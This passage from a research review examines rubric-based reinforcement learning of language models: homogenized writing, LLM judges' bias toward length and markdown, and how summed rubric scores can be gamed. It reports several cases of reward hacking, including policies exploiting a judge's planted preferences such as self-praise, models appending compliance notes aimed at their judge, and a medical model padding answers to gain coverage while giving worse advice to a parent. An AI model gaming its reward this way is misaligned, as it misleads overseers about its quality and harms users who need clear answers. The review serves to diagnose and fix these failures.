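It is less clear why the assistant prefers certain images. Recent web text includes a great deal of chatbot output, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 converges so readily because its pretraining data contained assistant-style answers. They did not search that data, and their preliminary analysis found that an image's frequency there does not by itself predict which image the model favors. The favored image also sometimes changed between the base model and the finished one, so later training has some influence on which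 cliché a user sees.

Sameness can affect a story's content as well as its phrasing. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse, and the model usually made the nurse a woman in a relationship with a man. He argues that models amplify whatever dominates their training data, and that alignment narrows their output further, but to a lesser degree. The nurse stories fit this account but don't establish it, because he did not compare stages of training.

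### Why any reward can narrow the answers

Reinforcement learning could also cause sameness regardless of what the reward measures. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) blames the usual objective of maximizing the average reward of the policy's answers. A policy can achieve the highest possible average by giving one best answer every time, so it gains nothing by keeping a second good answer in use.

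Their argument uses a simplified policy that chooses from a fixed list of answers. Answer $i$ has probability $p_i$, and its advantage $a_i$ is its reward minus the policy's current average. As training proceeds, the balance between two answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

Each answer's advantage is multiplied by its probability, because training samples an answer more often when the policy already gives it often. Suppose a policy responds to the question about the drooping basil with a short paragraph 60% of the time, an equally good set of steps 20% of the time, and useless advice the other 20%. The good answers earn 1 and the useless one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. The paragraph's term is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the steps' term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the paragraph's lead grows even though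 the two answers are equally good.

Sinha and colleagues say that collapse onto a few answers is eventually inevitable, even among answers with equal rewards. The equation supports a weaker conclusion when rewards are equal. As the useless advice disappears, the average reward approaches 1, the advantages of both good answers approach zero, and the pressure fades. But if one good answer gets a slightly higher reward, the pressure continues until that answer has replaced the other.

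This could make rubrics narrow a model's answers more than a right-or-wrong check does. A program that checks mathematics gives every correct solution the same reward, while a rubric with seven weighted criteria often scores one good answer slightly higher than another, as the basil rubric did. Nobody seems to have tested this by training the same policy with each kind of reward and comparing how varied the answers are.

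The Olmo 3 developers trained Think without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, yet its answers became slightly more varied in meaning during reinforcement learning. The collapse that Sinha and colleagues describe may therefore be too slow to matter in some real training runs, or other effects may outweigh it.

To correct this, they divide each reward by how often its answer appears in the group, so that rare good answers count for more. On a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one of them, while the corrected version found all four. They also tested the correction on puzzles with several valid solutions and on molecule design, but not on prose. Essays would be harder, because almost no two are identical and someone would have to decide which ones count as the same answer.

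Evidence from prose suggests that a reward can narrow writing even without a rubric. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) rewarded a policy for its own confidence in the text it produced. The policy collapsed toward highly probable text, with less variety and less meaningful content. This is an extreme case, because the reward directly favors predictable writing.

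### Rubrics for facts and their effect on fiction

If rubric training teaches general habits, they should also appear in writing that the rubrics never covered. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, came close to testing this. They trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 requests, half of them with source documents attached, using rubrics that listed the information a good answer should cover. Other copies of the model received different rewards on the same prompts. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 compare each model's creative writing with that of a fixed competitor:

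| Reward | Fully supported answers | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 21.4% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| No unsupported claims | 41.2% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Rubric coverage | 9.7% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 24.9 | 29.2% |

Training on lists of facts evidently changed how the model wrote fiction, and the judge rated the result higher. Penalizing unsupported claims had the opposite effect. The researchers found that this reward taught models to say less, which doesn't suit storytelling. Rubric coverage made little difference to creative writing in a second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose win rate went from 4.6% to 5.6%.

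These results don't show that rubric habits spread to fiction. Wang, Yang and colleagues did not measure style, recurring templates or variety in the stories. The rubric-trained model's other answers contained more than twice as many factual sentences, and if its stories also grew longer, the judge may have scored them higher for their length. The model might equally have learned to include everything a prompt asks for, which would help in fiction too.

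### Six stories at a time

In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how rubric training affects variety. They trained Qwen3-4B on writing prompts from RubricHub, once with the ordinary weighted sum and once with their method, RISE-RL, which adds temporary hints about criteria the model keeps missing. Neither run included a penalty for drifting from the original model.

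Each of the three models, counting the original, wrote six stories for each of 32 prompts. A DeepSeek model then compared the sets two at a time, without knowing which model had written which. It looked for differences in language, organization, point of view, tone and imagery, and gave an overall margin from −3 to +3, where 1 means that one set is slightly more varied. The instructions told it to ignore similarities that the prompt required and not to reward superficial changes such as new names. The researchers repeated every comparison three times with the sets and stories in different orders. They converted the average margin $\bar\delta$ into a score between 0 and 1:

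$$s=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\bar\delta}{6}$$

A model's final score is its average against the other two. RISE-RL's score was 5.8% higher than the original model's. If the original scored near the midpoint of 0.5, the difference is about 0.03, or a sixth of a point on the judge's scale of margins.

Hou and colleagues show the result for ordinary rubric training only as a bar in a chart, and RISE-RL's 5.8% gain over the original model isn't enough to work out whether ordinary rubric training made writing more or less varied. Each comparison splits one point between two models, so the three final scores add up to 1.5 if every comparison is valid. If the original model scored 0.50, RISE-RL would score about 0.53 and ordinary rubric training about 0.47, which is less varied than the original. If the original scored 0.48, both would score about 0.51, which is more varied. The gain also doesn't show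 that RISE-RL beat the original model head to head, because both models' scores include their comparisons with the ordinary rubric-trained model.

The researchers also assessed prose quality by having Claude Sonnet 4 score the stories on 22 criteria, some of which appear below. The second column of scores is for a model trained to imitate polished answers rather than to earn rewards.

| Criterion | Original | Imitation | Ordinary rubric training | RISE-RL |
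|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Higher is better* | | | | |
| Following instructions | 15.95 | 13.86 | 16.66 | 17.41 |
| Coherence | 15.32 | 12.82 | 14.93 | 16.19 |
| Elegant prose | 12.79 | 11.88 | 12.41 | 13.47 |
| *Lower is better* | | | | |
| Meandering | 6.99 | 10.63 | 8.26 | 6.19 |
| Overwrought | 8.38 | 10.23 | 9.71 | 7.94 |
| Unsurprising or uncreative | 9.19 | 9.67 | 8.84 | 8.13 |
| Purple prose | 7.82 | 8.94 | 8.84 | 7.21 |

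Ordinary rubric training made the stories follow instructions better and seem slightly less predictable, but also more florid and rambling. Seven of the nine faults on the full list got worse. Imitation did worse still, scoring below ordinary rubric training on all 22 criteria. That agrees with the Olmo 3 results, although the comparison is uneven because the imitating model trained on a mixture of subjects, while the others trained only on writing. RISE-RL used the same rubrics as ordinary rubric training and improved on the original model throughout, so the rubrics themselves did not force the model to write florid prose.

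Hou and colleagues also print one story from each version of a larger model, Qwen3-14B. The prompt asks for a story about part of a gladiator's day that has no combat scene and explains the weapon's personal significance. In the original model's story, the sword belonged to the narrator's father, and it is "not just a weapon" but a reminder of the lives he has taken. The other three stories use the same contrast, so the formula was present before rubric training and remained after it. The sword is a relationship in the imitating model's story, a relic of a dead brother in the ordinary rubric-trained model's, and a promise in RISE-RL's. The original and RISE-RL stories also share a title, "The Weight of the Gladius".

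The endings differ. Only the two rubric-trained models follow the story with a word count and notes on how it meets the prompt, and RISE-RL's notes list the smells and sounds one by one. With one story per model this could be chance, but the notes closely resemble the annotations that Llama 4 Maverick added to its number jokes for its judge. Both rubric-trained models also included the sword fight that the prompt ruled out. Claude Sonnet 4 still gave RISE-RL's story the highest mark of the four for following instructions.

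## Whether judges pay for length or for content

Rubric training often makes a policy's answers longer, for which there are two main explanations. The judge may have a verbosity bias and reward length itself, or it may be accurate and the answers may be longer because they cover more of the rubric. A better judge would fix a verbosity bias but would still reward coverage. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues did with a strong judge, the answers nearly tripled in length and also met more criteria, so the growth alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

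### From repeated lists to length-controlled scores

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of verbosity bias in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the new list before the old one. A five-item list, for example, became ten items. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two.

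Few real answers are padded so crudely. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared judges with people, using a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but often disagreed when they had chosen the shorter one. On a measure that compares a judge's accuracy in the two cases, where 0 means no bias, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The people also tended to prefer longer answers, and the judges exaggerated this tendency.

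The same tendency affected training on human preferences. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) grouped answers from before and after training by length. If training had improved the content, answers of similar length should have received more reward after training. On a set of general questions with human ratings, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups, so about 2% of the gain was independent of length. That share was 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

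Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. According to model judges, the resulting model beat the original in 56% of comparisons on the general questions, against 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. The judges were not simply choosing the longer answer. The length-trained model averaged 118 tokens per answer, while taking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Training for length had evidently changed the content too, perhaps because the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged mere repetition.

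By 2024, verbosity bias was distorting public rankings of models. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that one GPT-4 model could move its own win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether its prompt asked for brevity or for as much detail as possible. They corrected for this by predicting the judge's choices with a regression, which in simplified notation is

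$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\!\left(\theta+\phi\tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s}+\psi\gamma\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability, $\theta$ is the model's advantage over a baseline model, $\Delta L$ is how much longer its answer is, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\psi$ set how much length and difficulty matter. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero gives the win rate the model would have had if its answers were as long as the baseline's. After this correction, the same GPT-4 model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and a ranking based on human votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

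The correction works well for ranking models, but it doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it also lowers the scores of answers that are longer because they say more.

### What newer judges prefer

Judges have since diverged. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and meant to be no better. In other pairs, the answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used markdown formatting (headings, bold type and bullets). The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

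| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

When Soumik cut one answer short so that the longer one was more complete, all five judges chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore recognize useful length without rewarding filler. The preference for markdown was harder to justify. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. A policy trained on overall ratings from such a judge could easily learn to add headings and bullets.

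A judge may also favor informative answers whether or not they are correct. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined judges that compare answers about images, and separated a bias toward length from a bias toward informativeness. When the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When it was wrong in half of the pairs, they did only slightly better than chance. Correcting for length may not remove this bias, because a wrong answer can be detailed without being long.

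All these judges were choosing between whole answers. The evidence of verbosity bias is weaker when a judge scores one answer against a rubric. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models' scores for student essays differed from human scores mainly because the models were stricter or more lenient overall, not because they overvalued length. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 70B's scores correlated with essay length less strongly than human scores did. On another set of essays, they correlated with it somewhat more strongly than human scores did, though still fairly weakly.

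### The same score at twice the length

The most detailed evidence on rubric judges comes from Lin (2026), *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. Lin had two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, in subjects from chemistry to civics. Each model answered every question at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works before answering, so there were six sets of answers. The same six configurations then graded every set three times, using a rubric that included the official answer where the examiners had published one. They also graded a blank sheet, which always got zero, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks.

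Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, which could suggest a verbosity bias, but length alone does not explain the scores. For each of the six judges, the median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74, where 1 means that ranking by length and ranking by score give the same order. Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's (about 520 characters versus 230), but their average scores were almost the same (0.875 and 0.868). Luna's scores rose from 0.790 at low effort to 0.934 at high effort, while the length of its answers hardly changed.

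A judge that ignores length can produce both results. Suppose a rubric for the drooping basil has four equally weighted points. Two writers each answer three times, covering one point, then two, then all four. The terse writer uses 20 words per point and the wordy writer uses 46.

| Writer | Points covered | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Terse | 2 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Terse | 4 | 80 | 1.00 |
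| Wordy | 1 | 46 | 0.25 |
| Wordy | 2 | 92 | 0.50 |
| Wordy | 4 | 184 | 1.00 |

Across the six answers, the rank correlation between words and score is 0.72, but both writers average 0.58 even though one uses 2.3 times as many words as the other. Longer answers tend to score higher because each writer needs more words to make more points. Using more words to make the same point does not raise the score. Lin treats the exam results as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

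This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Luna's and Sonnet's answers differ in more than length. If Sonnet's were slightly weaker but the judges gave them a small bonus for length, the averages could also be equal. No human graded the answers, so there is no independent measure of their quality. The essays also provide little evidence about prose, because the six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another whatever guidance the judges had.

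The judges may also have avoided rewarding length because they had a definite answer to look for. When Lin removed the criteria from twelve of the questions but kept any official answer, the judges agreed with one another as well as before. When Lin also removed the official answers, a measure of agreement fell from 0.888 to 0.628, and scores rose by 0.074. Rubrics used in training often lack a complete reference answer, though some criteria, such as the one requiring 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate, supply part of one.

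### Asking the same model for more detail

Researchers can avoid comparing different writers by asking one model for answers of different lengths. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, using 406 clinical cases and rubrics written by physicians. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max to interpret each case three times, once concisely but completely, once ordinarily and once in detail. DeepSeek's median answer was 506 characters with the concise prompt and 1,905 with the detailed one, and Qwen's was 824 and 2,519.

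Scores rose with length for both models, by an average of 0.058 per 1,000 characters on a scale from 0 to 1. At that rate, detailed answers would score 0.08 to 0.10 higher than concise ones. That is a useful gain, given that the ten models in the main evaluation scored between 0.18 and 0.66 on these kinds of cases.

As Zhao, Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the prompts changed the content of the answers as well as their length. The added detail could earn points under their rubrics. In the cases based on laboratory reports, about a quarter of the criteria required the answer to state the relevant medical rule and name a source for it, usually a Chinese guideline. The prompts contained no request for sources, and a model is more likely to name one when told to go into detail.

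The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also seems to have been fairly accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues used it as their strong judge, and it matched the majority verdict of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 criteria. But the physicians did not check whether it made more mistakes on detailed answers than on concise ones, as a test for verbosity bias would need to do.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar pattern without changing the prompts. It compared answers to the same medical question that the same judge had evaluated, controlling for which model wrote them. On one set of questions, an answer twice as long placed 1.31 positions higher in the judge's ranking and scored 0.59 points higher on the rubric. This comparison can't separate length from content either.

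These findings are compatible with Lin's. The exam writers already earned nearly 90% of the marks, so longer answers could gain little. In the clinical cases, most models earned less than half of the points, and the laboratory cases had about eight criteria each. More text helps when there are rubric points left to earn. A policy usually has points left to earn at the start of rubric training, as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy did.

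### Which biases a policy learns

A policy can exploit a judge's bias only after discovering it. In their test environment, CHERRL, Wang, Hao and colleagues planted eight useless preferences in a judge, and six spread through a policy's answers. They also studied why some spread sooner than others.

For the first 60 training steps, before any feature had taken hold, they measured how closely each one was associated with good answers:

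$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{P(B\mid T)\,/\,\bigl(1-P(B\mid T)\bigr)}{P(B\mid \neg T)\,/\,\bigl(1-P(B\mid \neg T)\bigr)}$$

$B$ means the answer has the feature, and $T$ means it did the task well, with an ordinary rubric score above 0.5. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in others, and below 1, less common.

| Training prompts | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step when it took hold |
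|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words, such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction-following | Particular words, such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction-following | A fixed three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction-following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features with higher odds ratios took hold sooner on both kinds of prompt. This was also true when the researchers made the bonus smaller or larger in some of the runs, but six runs is a small sample.

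The required format spread much more slowly than the other features once the policy had found it. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Features that are harder for the model to produce apparently take longer to become common.

Length was not among the planted preferences. But the model can easily write more, and longer answers tend to score higher on the same question. If the pattern in CHERRL extends to length, a policy would find a judge's bias toward longer answers early and exploit it quickly. The bias would be hard to detect from rewards and word counts, because both would also rise if the answers' coverage improved.

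### Longer answers and the rubric-free test

Answers can grow longer even when the judge is accurate. Judging errors probably contribute, since length grew more under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, but rewards for coverage more likely caused most of the growth under their strong judge. Ryu and colleagues' shorter answers showed that coverage doesn't require so much text, but a better judge would not by itself penalize padding.

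Verbosity bias is a greater concern when researchers use rubric-free judges to decide whether training has improved the answers, because Soumik found clear preferences for length and formatting in that setting. The bias can't explain why Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the untrained model, which wrote shorter answers. It could help explain results in which the rubric-trained model wins with longer answers.

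In CHERRL, a model trained on instruction-following prompts with a planted bonus for praising itself scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following instructions. A model trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares whole answers, the self-praising model scored slightly higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the habits their models learned sometimes matched the judge's preferences.

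Before relying on a rubric-free judge, researchers could check whether it favors length with a simple test based on Zheng and colleagues' repeated lists. They would add a rephrased copy of the losing answer's content to that answer and run the comparison again. If the padded answer now wins, the judge is rewarding length.

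## Whether the fault lies in the criteria or in how points are added

Even if the judge made no mistakes and ignored length, its verdicts on the criteria would still have to be combined into one reward. The usual method is a weighted sum, so an answer that misses the most important point can make up the lost points by meeting easier criteria.

Suppose a parent writes that their one-month-old baby has a fever of 39°C. The rubric has four criteria of equal weight. One requires telling the parent to get the baby to a doctor immediately, and another requires a reminder to keep feeding the baby. The model gives the urgent advice in only 10% of its answers and the reminder in 50%. The urgent advice is rare because the model often fails to identify a fever at this age as dangerous.

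Under additive aggregation, the usual weighted sum, each criterion is worth a quarter of the reward. If the policy starts including the reminder in every answer, its average reward rises by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. It rises by the same amount if the policy gives the urgent advice in 60% of answers instead of 10%. The policy will probably learn the reminder first, because the reminder takes one stock sentence while the urgent advice takes better medical judgment.

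Conjunctive aggregation gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them:

$$r_{\text{and}}=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{j\in I_k}c_j}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $c_j$ is the verdict on criterion $j$, $I_k$ is a group of criteria and $W_k$ is the group's total weight. If the urgent advice and the reminder form one group, that group is worth half of the reward. Assuming that the policy meets the two criteria independently of each other, the same two improvements now earn different amounts:

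| Change in the policy | Weighted sum | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder in 100% of answers, up from 50% | +0.125 | +0.025 |
| Urgent advice in 60% of answers, up from 10% | +0.125 | +0.125 |

The reminder earns a fifth as much as before, because it counts only in the few answers that also give the urgent advice.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, raised the same objection to weighted sums while training a model to answer questions about images. Under their rule, an answer gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion, however many additional ones it meets. Their model did better than one they trained only on checkable final answers, but they also changed how the judging worked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

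### A long reply to a five-word message

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, tested the compensation argument by training Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub with an ordinary weighted sum, in three runs with different random seeds. It measured both rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, the kind of score that most work on rubric training reports. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether an answer makes the right decision for the person asking. One of these criteria checks whether an emergency referral is clear.

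Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The researchers then repeated the 300-step training and checked the model every 50 steps. More than half of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps.

One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria. One criterion rules out a referral so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The other requires the answer to ask for the missing details or give advice for each likely situation.

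The researchers also looked for the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and rescoring them on a scale from 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the answer's most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. The medical rubrics have around 30 criteria each, so a single omission lowers the reward only slightly, no matter how serious it is.

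### Changing one thing at a time

Other explanations are possible, since the trained model's answers were also four times as long and the model had drifted far from its starting point. The researchers therefore retrained it several times without changing what the criteria said:

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
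| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, triple weight for critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drifting | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model restored most of the appropriateness, but the model then learned little, with coverage rising by only 1.8 points. Weaker penalties reduced coverage without improving appropriateness much.

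Grouping is the most informative change. The researchers kept every criterion word for word, sorted the criteria into groups and told the judge that an answer had to meet all the criteria in a group. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third, and the wording of the criteria can't explain that gain.

They also ruled out the training data as the cause by training a model to imitate answers that RubricHub's developers had released, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model. Imitation beat every method in the table on appropriateness and roughly matched ProRubric on HealthBench coverage. It did worse elsewhere, losing 5.7 points on MedQA, a medical exam scored without a rubric, where ProRubric lost almost nothing. The comparison is uneven because the released answers covered all four subjects in the study.

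The control for the judge is limited because it changes only which model evaluated the finished models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the main evaluation, and GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven versions of the model in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But Doubao-mini supplied the reward in every reinforcement learning run. A related Doubao model gave credit that DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld on about a quarter of the physician criteria before training and nearly half afterward. The policy may therefore also have learned to exploit its judge, as Mahmoud and colleagues' policy did under a weak judge, and these controls can't measure how much of the damage that caused.

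### What regrouping recovers

ProRubric, the method the researchers recommend, does more than group criteria. A language model sorts the items in each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what to do next. It then rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves and adds a failure clause naming something that forfeits all credit for the group. (Rubicon's filter against self-praise similarly removed all credit for the whole answer.) The judge gives one verdict per group.

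After training with ProRubric, the model answered "My baby has a fever" in 5,277 characters and met both physician criteria. Average appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 36.8, still 17.3 points below the untrained model. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to adding up scores across groups, which still lets extra material earn reward. Qwen3-8B, a larger model, showed the same pattern, scoring 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the weighted sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric.

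Strict conjunction may not have caused the improvement. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3. A single overall rating of the answer against the original checklist scored 36.7. This is the implicit aggregation that had worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. An overall rating still allows compensation, since a judge can forgive a serious omission in an otherwise thorough answer. Unlike a fixed sum, it lets the judge decide how much to forgive.

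Other research on strict rules points in both directions. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, studied criteria that depend on one another. An answer shouldn't earn much for its use of evidence, for example, if its facts are wrong. They compared a plain sum with hard gating, which removes the credit completely when the prerequisite fails, and with their own method, GEAR, which only reduces it:

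$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\bigl(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

The judge's score for criterion $i$ is $p_i$, and $\hat q_j$ is the estimated probability that the answer meets prerequisite $j$. If the answer fails that prerequisite, it keeps a share $\lambda_{ji}$ of its credit for criterion $i$. Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9 for its use of evidence but only 0.3 for factual accuracy, which is a prerequisite. With $\lambda=0.2$, the credit for evidence falls to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. A model trained from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 over three benchmarks with the plain sum, 64.0 with hard gating and 72.6 with GEAR. Lv and colleagues consider hard gating brittle when the judge makes mistakes, because one wrong verdict can remove credit that the answer deserved.

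In instruction following, however, the strictest rule did best. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model scored 58.1% on their AdvancedIF benchmark after training with an all-or-nothing reward, 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met, and 55.7% with a mixture of the two. AdvancedIF gives credit only for answers that meet every criterion, which favors the all-or-nothing reward. But that standard makes sense for the task, since someone who gives six instructions usually wants the model to follow all six.

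A criterion's weight in the sum can also differ from its actual influence on the reward. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that use the judge's confidence in each verdict instead of a plain yes or no. If the judge is more decisive about headings than about tone, headings influence the reward more even when the two have equal weights. In their tests, correcting this imbalance lowered the share of answer groups that one judge ranked perfectly from 75.3% to 70.3%. However, they count a ranking as perfect when answers that meet more criteria come first, and anyone who accepts the compensation argument would dispute that this is the right order.

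### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models on science, dialogue and writing prompts. Two judges, who saw no rubric, then compared answers from before and after training on the weighted sum. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts. The last column gives the change in appropriateness, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored here with four general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and avoids repetition.

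| Subject | Untrained preferred (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | Untrained preferred (GPT-5.6-luna) | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, as in earlier studies. In science, they almost completely disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, but when it scored similar answers one criterion at a time, it found needless repetition in almost all of the trained model's answers. It evidently gave more weight to the added completeness than to the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. A result from a single rubric-free judge may therefore reflect that judge's priorities as much as the answers themselves.

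The results on writing tasks are strong evidence against any general claim that weighted sums make answers worse. The model trained with a weighted sum won nearly every comparison, and its WritingBench score rose from 49.2 to 64.6. ProRubric raised the score to 67.1, so regrouping helped a little, but performance had not collapsed without it.

The researchers can explain only part of the difference between subjects. Naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, and had no clear effect in science. This is consistent with medicine having the largest collapse. But adding relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward almost as much in writing (18.9 points) as in medicine (22.7), and the writing still improved. The rubrics also differ between subjects, averaging 7.5 criteria in science and 27 to 32 in the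 others, so four subjects aren't enough to tell whether the subject or the rubric matters.

Perhaps extra material does less harm in a story than in advice to a worried parent. A small model's stories may also be thin, which leaves more room for useful additions. But neither judge checked whether the stories were too alike, so the trained model could have won these comparisons while reusing the same plot.

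### Changing the criteria instead

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports an experiment that complicates its conclusion. The researchers added one criterion, worth between a sixth and a third of the total weight, to every medical checklist. It required the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With an ordinary weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did from grouping the original criteria.

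The researchers don't count this criterion as part of ProRubric because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, which is a fair reason to leave it out of the main comparison. For a developer, though, the result means that a missing criterion did about as much damage as the method of adding points. Combining the new criterion with ProRubric gave 43.1, and combining it with an overall rating gave 44.1. Both were still below the untrained model's 54.1.

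Four other projects also concentrated on the criteria. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, added criteria that separate excellent answers from merely good ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, looked for loopholes in each rubric before training, while Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, revised the rubrics as the model changed. Yang and colleagues kept the rubrics as they were but ignored a random part of each one at every training step, a method they call Rubric Dropout. The projects used different models and judges, so the rows below aren't comparable with one another:

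| Repair | Test | Ordinary rubrics | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer criteria (Zhang and colleagues) | HealthBench | 30.0 | 35.1 |
| Closed loopholes (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| Evolving rubrics (Wu and colleagues) | HealthBench | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| Random half ignored (Yang and colleagues) | HealthBench's hardest prompts | 28.2 | 30.1 |

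Zhang and colleagues start from a formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

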